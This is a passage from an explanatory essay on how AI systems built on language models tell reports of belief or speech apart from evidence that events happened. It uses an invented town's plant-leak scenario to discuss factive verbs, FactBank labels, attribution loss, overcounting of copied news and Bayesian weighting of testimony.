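# How AI systems tell what people believe happened from evidence that it happened

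## What a report of belief says, and what it is evidence for

AI systems built on language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text, now summarize news, answer questions from documents and carry out tasks that depend on what those documents contain. Many of the sentences they process state that somebody says, believes, fears or doubts that something happened, rather than that it happened. A system that has to find out what happened must distinguish these reports from direct statements about events, and must also detect when many articles rely on a single interview. Philosophers and linguists have studied sentences about belief for more than a century, but researchers started measuring how language models handle them much more recently.

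Suppose a system reads twelve articles about Harnwick, an invented town with a paint plant on its river. Ten are reprints of one news agency story, whose key sentence is "Residents believe the plant leaked." The eleventh is a column whose writer says, "The plant leaked, and the owners should pay for it." The twelfth quotes a county inspector, who said she had sampled the water just downstream of the plant and found no solvent. A user asks the system whether the plant leaked.

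### What each sentence commits its author to

"Residents believe the plant leaked" is an attitude report, a sentence saying that someone believes, says, fears or doubts something. The clause inside it, "the plant leaked," is the embedded claim. In *Attitude Reports*, the linguist Thomas Grano also counts sentences such as "Beatrix says it's raining" as attitude reports. Saying something is not strictly a state of mind, but Grano thinks it would be a mistake to leave out reports of speech because they share so much of their grammar and meaning with reports of belief. The article about the inspector therefore contains an attitude report too. The columnist's sentence is a world report, meaning that its author vouches that the leak happened.

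A source's commitment to a claim is how far that source vouches for it, whether or not the claim is true. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The author vouches that Trurit said this but takes no position on whether it is phasing out the routers. The commitment to that second claim belongs to Trurit, a nested source, meaning a person or body whose claim the author passes on. Likewise, the wire reporter vouches that the residents hold their belief about the leak, but only the residents vouch for the leak itself. Taking no position is different from doubting, since the reporter could file the same sentence whether they privately thought the residents were right or wrong.

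In *Perceiving* (1957), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm gave a test for sentences of this kind, which is that neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause inside is true or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" passes, since both it and "James does not believe there are tigers in India" leave open whether there are tigers in India. A few verbs, such as "know," presuppose that their clause is true. So the wire story can be accurate even if nothing leaked from the plant, and the news agency would then have nothing to correct. Some models mishandle true reports of false beliefs. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, the data scientist James Zou describes telling a chatbot that he believes people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asking what he believes. The model debunks the myth and does not acknowledge the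 belief.

A summary can misreport residents' beliefs even if it keeps the words "residents believe". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* uses the case of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman is strong but does not believe that Clark Kent is strong, though they are the same man. Suppose a large chemical company owns the Harnwick plant, and hardly anyone in town knows it. "Residents believe the chemical company polluted the river" refers to the right plant but attributes to the residents an accusation they never made. Philosophers dispute whether such a rewording makes the sentence false or only misleading, but either way it gives readers the wrong idea.

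### How a belief can be evidence

Logic leaves the embedded claim open, and yet the residents' belief may tell us something about the river. They live beside it, and some of them may have smelled solvent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the general condition: an observation supports a claim if and only if the observation is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then takes a short form:

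posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before an observation, and posterior odds are the odds after it.

Suppose that before reading anything, the system gives a leak that week a probability of 10 percent, which is prior odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the probability of a reporter finding residents who believe there was a leak is 0.6 if there was one and 0.15 if there wasn't, since people sometimes blame the plant for a smell from somewhere else. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.15 = 4, so the posterior odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent. The wire story has roughly tripled the probability of a leak, but more likely than not, nothing leaked.

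These figures are invented, and the strength of the evidence depends on the second one. If residents blamed the plant for every bad smell, they would be as likely to believe it had leaked when it hadn't as when it had. The ratio would then be 1, and their belief would be no evidence of a leak, even though "Residents believe the plant leaked" would still be true.

It follows that grammar is a poor guide to the strength of evidence. The columnist makes the firmest statement of the twelve articles, but a columnist who had merely read the wire story would probably have written the same column whether or not there was a leak. The inspector's finding reaches the system in the same grammatical form as the residents' belief, inside a report of what somebody said. It deserves more weight because she took samples, and a sizeable leak would probably have shown up in them. (It might not have, if she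 came three days late.)

Language models give hearsay somewhat less weight than plain information. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short everyday scenes and asked how probable another statement was, before and after adding one new sentence. The new sentence came with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that." Across 15 model set-ups, the new sentences moved the probabilities in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. The hearsay wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15, and in several set-ups it also made the probabilities move the wrong way more often. Jhang does not call this discount too small, because the data establish only which way a sentence should move the probability, not how far. The right discount would also depend on whether the "someone" was the inspector or the columnist.

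### Attribution loss and overcounting

Attribution loss means restating an attitude report as a world report. For example, a wire story reads "residents believe the plant leaked," and the system writes "the plant leaked." Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) proposed the term in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* as a category for checking AI tools in newsrooms. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, using up to 300 news, legal and scholarly documents as the source material. Of 40 responses, 12 contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. Few of these involved invented names or numbers. More often, a tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers, or asserted as its own a worry that a news article had quoted. Sometimes a phrase such as "is seen as" kept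 a trace of the attribution but did not identify who held the view. The study is better evidence that the error exists than of how often it occurs now, because one annotator coded all the responses, they covered only one topic, and the products date from the summer of 2025.

Overcounting means treating more reports as more evidence when the added reports carry no new information. In Harnwick, it means going from "ten outlets carry it" to "it is almost certain." Once the agency has sent out its story, whether a paper prints it depends on whether the paper subscribes and has space, and hardly at all on what happened at the plant. Each further reprint therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reprints do not even show that the belief is widespread in Harnwick, since the reporter may have spoken to four people.

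*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) defines reports as independent if their reporters gathered information separately, and as copies if they repeat an earlier report word for word, with edits or in new wording. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019, the researchers' software matched 18.9 percent to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from and the software could not recognize reworded copies. Of 150 matched pairs the researchers sorted, 52 were the same agency story, 40 were articles that one owner had shared among its own publications, and 27 were false matches, mostly pages with the same standard text. They also found that reprints alone made two smaller language models accept many more false claims.

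People also overcount repeated claims from a single source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) had 240 American adults read mock news articles on whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favorable articles that cited four different experts, and one unfavorable article. A second group read the same set, but with all four favorable articles citing the same expert. A third read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, confidence was 15 points higher with four experts than in the third group, and 13 points higher with one expert cited four times. Most readers could identify afterwards which experts had appeared, so they had not overlooked the repetition. Repetition might have justified some added confidence if each journalist had checked the expert before citing him, so the study also tested student essays, whose writers could not have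 checked anything. The gains were still 12 points with four experts and 11 with one.

A system can make either error without the other. If it reads just one of the ten reprints and answers, "The plant leaked," it has lost the attribution but cannot have overcounted. If it reads all twelve articles and answers, "Residents believe the plant leaked, and since ten outlets carry the story, a leak is almost certain," it has kept the attribution but counted one set of interviews ten times. Comparing the answer with the article sentence by sentence would expose the first error. Catching the second would require knowing where each article's information came from, because every article really does contain the sentence. No outlet confirmed the leak, so an answer such as "Ten outlets confirm that the plant leaked" makes both errors.

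### Where the errors enter

A summarizer is the simplest case. The user's full text goes into the prompt, the input that a language model reads before it writes, and the model then writes a shorter version word by word. Attribution loss happens during the writing, when a phrase like "residents believe" is easy to cut. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. In plain paraphrases of scientific findings, the certainty changed in 37.5 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the model. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were one and a half to two times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Human judges agreed only weakly with one another about such shifts, though the judging model matched their consensus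 better than the average person did. Overcounting requires more than one article. It can happen when a model reads all twelve, with ten articles on one side and the inspector alone on the other, and has to decide what to put first and how firmly to state it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search before the writing. A developer splits a collection of documents into passages. When a question arrives, a search program scores the passages for relevance and places the best few in the prompt, and the model answers from those. Splitting can separate a claim from its attribution, if "Residents gave this account" falls in one passage and "The plant leaked on Monday night" in the next. The search can lead to overcounting, because near-identical passages get near-identical scores. If the prompt has room for five passages, five reprints of the wire story could fill it and leave the inspector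 out. Even if she is included, repetition may outweigh her credibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition could reverse models' preference for more credible sources. The writing step carries the same risk as in a summarizer. In the TikTok study, NotebookLM, which retrieves passages and cites them, had unsupported statements in 2 of 15 responses, against 10 of 25 for the other two tools together, but Hagar and colleagues saw attributed opinions turn into plain statements with and without retrieval.

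A tool-using agent works in a loop. The model issues a command, such as a web search or a database query, the software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model chooses its next command based on everything so far. Many agents also write notes for later steps or send messages to other agents. If an agent that has read the wire story writes only "plant leaked Monday" in its notes, every later step that relies on the note lacks the attribution, including a step that closes the town's water intake. Overcounting occurs when separate searches lead to the same story on different sites, or when several agents report back after reading the same material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents sharing a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may supply much less independent information than three separate sources would.

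### Three views of what a system should do

One view is that the system should record who says what about the Harnwick plant and leave open whether it leaked. A second is that the system should treat every report as evidence about the leak, and weigh each one by how reliable its source is and how independent it is of the other reports. A third is that wide agreement is a guide to truth, so if most of the town believes the plant leaked, that alone counts in favor of a leak.

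## The view that a system should record who says what

A system built on this view attributes each claim to the person who made it and doesn't add a verdict. If asked whether the Harnwick plant leaked, it would answer roughly, "Residents believe it did, and a columnist says it did. A county inspector says she sampled the water just downstream and found no solvent."

One argument for only recording who says what is that the system has twelve articles and no access to the river. A reader can check in the wire story that the accusation comes from residents, but can't determine from the articles alone whether solvent reached the water. The record is also easy to correct. If it emerges that the inspector came three days late, a user with the record can discount her finding, while a user who was told only "the plant did not leak" wouldn't know that the answer relied on it.

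Users also differ in whom they trust. Saurí (2008), in *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines*, discusses a news report in which Slobodan Milosevic's son said that his father's death in detention in The Hague was murder. Saurí notes that followers of the former Yugoslav president may take this as fact, while other people think it utterly false. Both groups can use a record that the son said it. If a system gives only its own decision about whether the death was murder, it mainly serves readers who would have judged the son's claim the same way.

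In some work, the user needs to know what a person believes. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, give the example of a patient who tells a doctor, "I believe I have cancer." A note that read "patient has cancer" would be dangerous, but leaving the statement out because the scan was clear would omit the reason for the visit.

### Why the claim does not follow from the belief

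In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave an account of belief sentences that linguists still teach. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Some of these worlds fit everything a person believes, and others conflict with it. The definition is then:

"*a* believes that *p*" is true if and only if *p* is true in every world compatible with what *a* believes.

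Suppose the only open questions at Harnwick are whether the plant leaked on Monday and whether a farm upstream sprayed its fields that day. That makes four possible worlds. The residents are sure about the leak and have no opinion about the farm, so two worlds fit their beliefs, one with spraying and one without. The plant leaked in both, so "Residents believe the plant leaked" is true. It is still true if the farm sprayed and the plant did not leak, because the definition concerns only the worlds that fit the residents' beliefs, and the actual world need not be one of them. For knowledge, Hintikka added the requirement that the actual world always be among the compatible ones, which is why a person can believe something false but cannot know it.

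The definition also separates two sentences that are easy to confuse. "Residents do not believe the plant leaked" is true if at least one world without a leak fits their beliefs, so it covers residents who have no opinion. "Residents believe the plant did not leak" is true only if every world that fits their beliefs is without a leak. White, Rudinger and colleagues (2018), in *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models*, point out that people who read "Jo doesn't believe that Bo left" tend to infer that Jo believes Bo didn't leave. A careful record would keep the original wording, since choosing either reading might misstate what Jo thinks.

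Hintikka's account has a known flaw in that it implies people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in *Introduction to Semantics*, have students work out that, on this account, anyone who believes that George won also believes that George or Sam won. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the account also implies that anyone who believes that two plus two is four believes that the square root of 60,025 is 245, which very few people have ever considered. The result about the leak still holds, because it requires only that the actual world may not be among the worlds compatible with the residents' beliefs. But a system that records that residents believe the plant leaked should not infer that they also believe any logical consequence of it.

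### Verbs that commit the author too

An author who uses certain verbs to report a state of mind also vouches for the embedded claim. The linguists Kiparsky and Kiparsky sorted English verbs and adjectives into two lists in their 1970 paper *Fact*. The factive list includes "regret," "be aware," "ignore" and "resent," and the non-factive list includes "believe," "claim," "allege," "assert" and "conclude." A speaker who uses a factive verb presupposes the embedded claim, which means taking its truth for granted and saying something else about it.

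The test for a verb is whether the commitment survives when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. A reporter who writes "The owners regret that the plant leaked," "The owners do not regret that the plant leaked," or "Do the owners regret that the plant leaked?" takes the leak for granted each time. With "claim" in place of "regret," none of the three versions commits the reporter to a leak. When the commitment survives, linguists say that the embedded claim projects. The test also separates presupposing from asserting. "It is true that the plant leaked" commits its speaker to a leak, but "It is not true that the plant leaked" denies one, so "true" is not factive.

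A system that treated every clause after a mental verb as somebody's opinion would misread some articles. Anyone who says "Mary didn't realize that it was raining," an example from Karttunen (1971), has to accept that it was raining. If a thirteenth article about Harnwick contained "The inspector did not realize that the plant had leaked," the system should record that the article's author treats the leak as fact and presents the inspector as unaware of it.

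According to *Facts, Factives, and Contrafactives*, English, French and German have no clear example of a verb that attributes a belief and marks it as false. A reporter who thinks the residents are mistaken has to add a word, as in "residents wrongly believe." If a summarizer cuts "wrongly," the sentence becomes a neutral report of what the residents believe.

Some expressions don't fit neatly into either list. Kiparsky and Kiparsky counted "make clear" as factive, but Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, note that one can say without contradiction that Joan made clear the groom was unreliable, and that she was wrong. Even "know" is sometimes used for false beliefs, as when people write that everyone "knew" stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors traced ulcers to a bacterial infection. Degen and Tonhauser ran six experiments on 20 verbs and similar expressions,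 measuring how far people took the embedded claim to project and how far they took it to follow from the sentence. The supposedly factive expressions varied a good deal, and the results gave little support for a sharp line between them and the rest.

Builders of test sets still often divide verbs into those that guarantee the embedded claim is true and those that do not. In *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021) used 15 verbs of the first kind, such as "see" and "admit," and 15 of the second, such as "hear" and "argue." They acknowledged that context and background knowledge shift such judgments. It is therefore safer for a system that records claims to keep the source's verb than to replace it with a yes or no about whether the claim is true.

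### Speech, rumor and grammar

Like "believe", "say" leaves open whether the reported claim is true, but it describes a public act rather than a state of mind. A company lawyer can say that the plant is sound while thinking otherwise. Changing "the company said" to "the company believes" therefore adds something the article's author did not assert, even though both phrases attribute the claim to the company.

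Some attributions don't name their source. Saurí's examples include "Iraq is believed to have the ability to deliver chemical weapons" and "There have been reports of wholesale looting." Under her guidelines, both introduce a source, because somebody other than the author must hold the belief or have made the reports. "The move seemed aimed at heading off more trouble" introduces no other source, because the impression is the author's own. A faithful system would leave an anonymous source anonymous and not attribute the claim to "experts."

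Some languages build attribution into their grammar. German does it with the auxiliary verbs *sollen* and *wollen*, which otherwise mean roughly "should" and "want." "Die Fabrik soll Lösungsmittel in den Fluss geleitet haben" means "The factory reportedly discharged solvent into the river." "Der Besitzer will nichts gewusst haben" means "The owner claims to have known nothing." Cuzco Quechua, spoken in the Peruvian Andes, has a short word ending for claims the speaker got from others. Linguists call such markers evidentials. Rooryck writes in a survey that evidentials indicate both the source of a piece of information and an assessment of it, and that many of them developed from verbs of saying or perceiving.

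Evidentials show that an attribution can be very short, which weakens a common complaint that attributed prose is clumsy. But they can also be mistranslated. A system that summarizes German news in English has to recognize that *soll* can mean "reportedly" in one sentence and "is supposed to" in the next. The choice is harder in subordinate clauses, where Schenner's *Double Face Evidentials in German* found three interpretations of such verbs, depending partly on the verb of the main clause.

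### How FactBank turns this into labels

FactBank is the most developed attempt to make such a record. *FactBank 1.0* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) contains 208 newspaper and broadcast reports, over 77,000 words and punctuation marks in all, with labels on the events mentioned. For each event, annotators marked which sources take a stand on it and what stand each one takes. The first part of a label shows whether the source presents the event as certain (CT), probable (PR) or possible (PS), and the second part, a plus or minus sign, shows whether the source presents it as happening or not happening. Uu means that the source does not know or does not commit. CTu means that the source knows the answer but the reader does not, as in "The inspector knows whether the plant leaked."

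Murzaku and Rambow's sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers" contains two events and needs three labels.

| Event | Whose view | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | the author | CT+ | The author vouches that Trurit made the statement. |
| phasing out | the author | Uu | The author only passes on Trurit's statement. |
| phasing out | Trurit, according to the author | CT+ | The author presents Trurit as stating it without reservation. |

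Under Saurí's test for the middle row, an author has not committed if the story could continue either way without sounding odd. Here the next sentence could be "Half of them are already gone" or "But it has just ordered ten thousand more." But after "Trurit may phase out legacy routers," an author could not go straight on to say that it certainly won't. The author has presented the event as possible, so the label would be PS+.

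Changing the verb or negating it can change the labels. In "The owners said the plant leaked," the leak is Uu for the author and CT+ for the owners. In "The owners knew the plant leaked," the leak is CT+ for both. In "The owners did not know the plant leaked," the leak is CT+ for the author and Uu for the owners.

Longer chains need more care. Suppose a blogger writes, "A trade magazine reported that Trurit said it is phasing out legacy routers." The blogger vouches only that the magazine ran the report. On Saurí's rules, the phasing out is Uu for both the blogger and the magazine. It is also Uu for Trurit according to the blogger, who does not vouch that Trurit said anything. It is CT+ only for Trurit according to the magazine according to the blogger. A system summarizing the Harnwick wire story is in a similar position, because it has only the agency's account of what residents said. Strictly,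 it should write that the agency reports that residents believe the plant leaked. Leaving out the agency is usually harmless when nobody doubts its quotations, but it removes a clue that ten papers were printing the same interviews.

Two of Saurí's rules separated recording what sources say from judging whether it is true. Annotators had to treat all sources as equally reliable, so "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" and "China says it is able to contain bird flu" get matching labels with opposite signs. They also had to ignore their knowledge of the world and the rest of the article. For example, near the end of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a sentence begins "Iraq said it invaded Kuwait because of disputes over oil and money," and under this second rule the journalist counts as uncommitted on whether the invasion happened. The rule keeps annotators consistent,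 but a summarizer that followed it would understate what the journalist vouched for. To avoid this, the summarizer would have to use the whole article.

Recording nested sources is also hard to automate. The best of the early-2025 models Murzaku and Rambow tested scored only 25.3 out of 100 on them.

FactBank's labels come from trained annotators following rules, but two other datasets record how ordinary readers interpret such sentences. For MegaVeridicality, researchers put verbs into sentences such as "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" and "Someone didn't know that a particular thing happened." Ten people read each sentence and answered "yes," "maybe or maybe not" or "no" when asked whether the thing happened. Because the sentences have almost no other content, differences in the answers must come from the verb and the construction around it. The original set covered 375 verbs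 in active sentences and 169 in passive ones such as "Someone was told that a particular thing happened." White and colleagues added infinitives, bringing the total to 3,938 sentences.

A list of verbs is not enough to tell whether an event happened, because the same verb can imply something different when an infinitive follows it. "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" implies that Bo left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that he stayed. Readers took "Someone was misinformed that something happened" as a strong sign that it hadn't.

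CommitmentBank, which Marie-Catherine de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published in 2019, by contrast uses naturally occurring text, with 45 verbs and similar expressions. Degen and Tonhauser report that the claims embedded under traditional factives were among those that projected most, but that no clear gap separated them from the others. This suggests recording an author's commitment as a matter of degree and judging it from the passage as well as the verb. Both datasets cover only the author's view, however. Applied to the Trurit sentence, they would show that the author is neutral about the routers but omit Trurit's own commitment, which is the most important part of a record of who says what.

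### When the belief is not the point

A belief report gives information about the believer, but in conversation people often use one to answer a question about something else. If someone asks whether to take an umbrella and hears "Jo thinks it's raining," the answer is about the weather. Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, drew attention to this use, in which the speaker chooses the verb to show the listener how to take the claim, including how far to rely on it.

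Simons, in *Observations on Embedding Verbs, Evidentiality, and Presupposition*, shows that the main point of a sentence about a belief, meaning whatever makes the sentence relevant, can be either what the person believes or the person's state of mind. "Henry thinks that Louise was with Bill last night" can answer "Who was Louise with last night?", and then the main point is that she was with Bill. It can also answer "What is bothering Henry?", and then the main point is Henry's state of mind. "Residents believe the plant leaked", from the Harnwick wire story, can also be used in both ways. It offers an explanation of the smell in an article about Monday's smell, but in an article about why the town's shops have sold out of bottled water, it explains why people bought the water.

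Simons argues that "think" does not have two meanings here. She imagines a language just like English except that "believe" can only describe a state of mind. Asked who Louise was with last night, a speaker who did not know for sure might still answer, "Henry believes that she was with Bill." The listener expects an answer to her question, so she would work out that the speaker is offering Henry's belief as a possible answer and lacks the evidence to say it outright. Since listeners could reach this reading without a second meaning, there is no need to suppose one. Without a grammatical sign to separate the two uses, a system that sees only the sentence cannot tell whether the speaker is describing Henry's state of mind or suggesting who Louise was with.

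This is a problem for a strict version of the view, which treats a belief report only as information about the believer. Asked whether the plant leaked, a strict system would reply that the wire story describes what residents believe and does not address the question. But if the reporter included their belief as the best available account of the smell, the system would be misreading the story by following a rule meant to guarantee faithful reading.

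Someone who holds this view can give up the strict rule and still keep the attribution. Simons's own evidence supports this. Suppose A asks why Louise has stopped coming to meetings, and B answers, "Henry thinks that she's left town." C might object, "But she hasn't. I saw her yesterday." C would then be rejecting the proposed answer but not contradicting B, who never said that Louise had left. C might instead object, "No he doesn't," which would contradict B. So B asserted that Henry thinks it, even though Henry's thoughts were not the point. A summarizer that turns B's answer into "Louise has left town" keeps the main point but drops the only thing B asserted. It could keep both by writing "Possibly because she's left town, according to Henry."

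A sentence in English can record who says what by stating the claim first and the attribution second, as in "The plant leaked, residents say." This form gives a user the relevant information at once, but a later edit for length can easily remove the attribution because it comes last.

The strength of the hedge should depend on whose belief it is. Urmson noted that reporting what others believe does not generally imply that it is true. By contrast, a columnist who writes "I think the plant leaked" is making a weak claim that it did, and FactBank's guidelines label the first-person "I think" as probable for that reason. Saurí and Simons differ on how sure the believers are in a reporter's sentence such as "Residents think the plant leaked." Saurí labels a belief that "many experts thought" as certain for the experts, whereas Simons takes "Henry thinks" to imply that Henry is not fully committed.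 A summary that keeps the word "think" does not have to choose between these readings.

An author can also report a belief in order to reject it. "Henry, the idiot, thinks she failed calculus," in answer to a question about which course Louise failed, conveys that it was not calculus. A record that kept only "Henry thinks she failed calculus" would be accurate about Henry but would omit the author's view. A factive verb such as "discover" can also introduce a claim that is new to the listener, as in "Henry discovered that she had a job interview at Princeton." In *Focus, Evidentiality and Soft triggers*, Abrusán sets out to predict when "discover," "know" and similar verbs allow this. The speaker still vouches for the claim, so a system may infer from "discovered" that the author accepts it, but not that readers already knew it.

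### Whether a system that only attributes answers the question

The most common complaint about this view is that a user who asks whether a plant leaked gets a list of people instead of an answer. Recording each source's grounds along with their name partly addresses this. For example, a system could report: "Residents, some of whom smelled solvent, believe the plant leaked; a columnist says it did without giving a source; an inspector sampled the water and found no solvent." This gives no verdict, but most users could form one from it within seconds. The complaint is fair when the list omits grounds, because the user sees only two parties for a leak and one against, which encourages them to decide by counting sources.

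The rest of the complaint is harder to answer. A system that can mention everyone in twelve articles has to leave most people out when it processes twelve thousand. Saurí's rule that all sources are equally reliable suits annotation, where labels should reflect the text and not the annotator's politics, but it doesn't help in choosing whom to mention. Putting the inspector before the columnist treats the inspector as more important, whether or not the user is told.

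Attribution can also mislead. In Simons's analysis, a listener who hears "Henry thinks that p" concludes that the speaker was not in a position to say p outright. Users can draw the same inference from a machine's answers. "According to historians, the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" is true and correctly attributed, but it suggests doubt about a settled fact. A system that attributed everything would mislead its users about settled matters, and they might then learn to ignore its attributions when there is real doubt.

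Defenders of the view can respond by treating recording claims and judging them as separate steps. The system first records who claims what and on what grounds. If the user wants to know what happened, it then gives an answer, marks it as its own, and points to the entries that support it. This response concedes that recording is only part of the job, but keeps the rule that motivated the view, that the system must not repeat a source's claim in its own voice merely because the source made it. The record also helps anyone who later weighs the evidence, because estimating how probable a report would be if the plant hadn't leaked requires knowing whose report it is.

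A record of who said what may be all that anyone wants from minutes, transcripts and medical histories. But Harnwick's water manager has to decide on Monday night whether to close the town's intake, before anyone takes another sample. She also needs an estimate of how likely a leak is, which the record does not provide.

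## The view that reports are evidence to be weighed by reliability and independence

The water manager has to choose between closing the intake and leaving it open, and doing nothing means leaving it open. If closing it would cost the town $10,000 in trucked-in water, and leaving it open during a leak would cost $50,000, closing is the better bet whenever the probability of a leak is above 20 percent.

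On the second view, the system should estimate that probability for her by calculating a likelihood ratio for each report and combining the ratios. The best argument for this view is that there is little other evidence to use. Nearly everything people know about a river they have never visited, or about the last century, came from someone's report.

### Whether trust has to be earned first

Philosophers call such reports testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines as a speaker's assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. They disagree about what entitles the hearer to believe it. David Hume argued in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that nothing in a statement guarantees the fact it describes, and that we believe witnesses only because we have found that what they say usually matches the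 facts. He concluded that our trust should be as strong as that record, and weaker when witnesses are few, contradict one another or have an interest in what they say.

Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people trust what others say before they have any record of how reliable those others are. He thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they are told. He argued that small children believe almost anything and learn from experience when not to. If trust came from experience, they would trust the least, since they have the least experience.

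In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady asked whose experience Hume had in mind. One person's experience is far too limited, because hardly anyone has personally checked more than a small fraction of what others have told them. If Hume meant humanity's experience, the argument is circular, because each of us knows about that experience only through testimony. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

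In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) was not convinced that Hume's side had lost. A young child mostly hears people talk about things that both of them can see, such as a cat. She can see that the speaker is looking at the cat, so she has some evidence of her own that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman did not press the point very hard, and it is of little help to a system that only reads documents, which can compare reports only with other reports. This is the predicament Coady described. An agent that can query a river gauge is slightly better off, because it can check some reports against the gauge's readings.

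Suppose the system finds a story about the leak on a website it has not seen before. A strict follower of Hume would give the story a likelihood ratio of 1 until the site has a track record, which leaves the probability of a leak at 10 percent. A follower of Reid would give the story some weight from the start. Goldman quotes a principle of this kind from the philosopher Tyler Burge, which says that a person may accept something that is presented as true and is intelligible, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

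In practice the system can use the record of similar sites. Suppose half of them check their stories and half print anything. The probability that a checking site would run this story is 0.6 if the plant had leaked and 0.1 if it hadn't, while for the other sites it is 0.6 either way. For a site of unknown type, the probability averages 0.6 if there was a leak and 0.35 if there wasn't. The story is therefore about 1.7 times as likely to run if there was a leak, which raises the chance of a leak from 10 to 16 percent. Hume could accept this calculation as an inference from experience. Coady would point out that the system learned about the other sites from more reports.

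The dispute matters less once the system has any information about the source. Goldman imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby calls out the make and color of each passing car. You might reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Default trust also cannot settle a disagreement, because it applies equally to both sides. Choosing between the residents and the inspector requires facts about them, such as who took samples.

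A source's interests are often the easiest of these facts to find. If the plant's owners deny a leak, the denial is weak evidence, because they would probably deny it whether or not it happened. An admission would be strong evidence, since companies rarely admit to leaks that did not happen. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap might come from companies choosing to test more promising drugs, but a reader should still expect company-funded studies to reach favorable conclusions and treat those conclusions as weaker evidence.

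A source's past accuracy may be the best guide, but a novice seems unable to judge it without already knowing the answers. Goldman's solution is to wait until the novice can check them. In 2000 only an astronomer could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A system can likewise compare a newspaper's early reports on past spills with the test results that came out later. This record is most useful if the old cases resemble the new one, since a newspaper that is reliable on council budgets may be poor on chemistry.

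### Multiplying the evidence

A new case with the same prior odds of 1 to 9 shows how reports combine. An angler tells a local radio station that he saw dead fish below the plant. Such a report has a probability of 0.3 if the plant leaked and 0.1 if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of a leak rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent, which is enough to justify closing the intake.

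Two more people then come forward. A plant worker says that a tank overflowed, and a chemistry teacher says that she found solvent in a jar of river water. Neither has heard about the angler or the other, and each report is also three times as likely if there was a leak. The system multiplies the ratios:

posterior odds = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/9

That gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. If the second and third reports were websites repeating the angler's story from the radio, their ratios would be 1, and the probability would stay at 25 percent.

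| Reports | Odds of a leak | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Two independent | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Three independent | 27 to 9 | 75% |
| Three copies of one report | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Ten copies, wrongly counted as independent | 59,049 to 9 | 99.98% |

The error grows quickly with the number of copies. In the last row, ten copies of one man's account of some fish justify a probability of 25 percent, but a system that multiplies their ratios reaches near certainty.

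Multiplying is legitimate only if the reports are conditionally independent. Let H be the claim that the plant leaked, and let R₁ and R₂ be two reports. The assumption has two parts:

P(R₂ | H and R₁) = P(R₂ | H)

P(R₂ | not-H and R₁) = P(R₂ | not-H)

In words, once we take as given either that the plant leaked or that it didn't, learning of the first report does not change the probability of the second. One report can still be a clue to the other, so the two need not be independent in the everyday sense, and reports from good sources can't be. Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two students who each get five out of every six true-or-false questions right will give the same answer at least two thirds of the time, even if they have never met. Their agreement is useful because it comes from the truth influencing both of them.

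Reports can fail the test even when nobody copied anyone else. Suppose four more anglers say they saw dead fish. They are all honest and went to the river separately, but nearly anyone who walks past dead fish below the plant will see them, whatever killed them. If the fish died because the farm upstream sprayed its fields, all five anglers' reports wrongly suggest a leak at the plant, for the same reason. Even the reports from the worker, the angler and the teacher fit the assumption only roughly, since a big leak would make all three more likely than a small one would.

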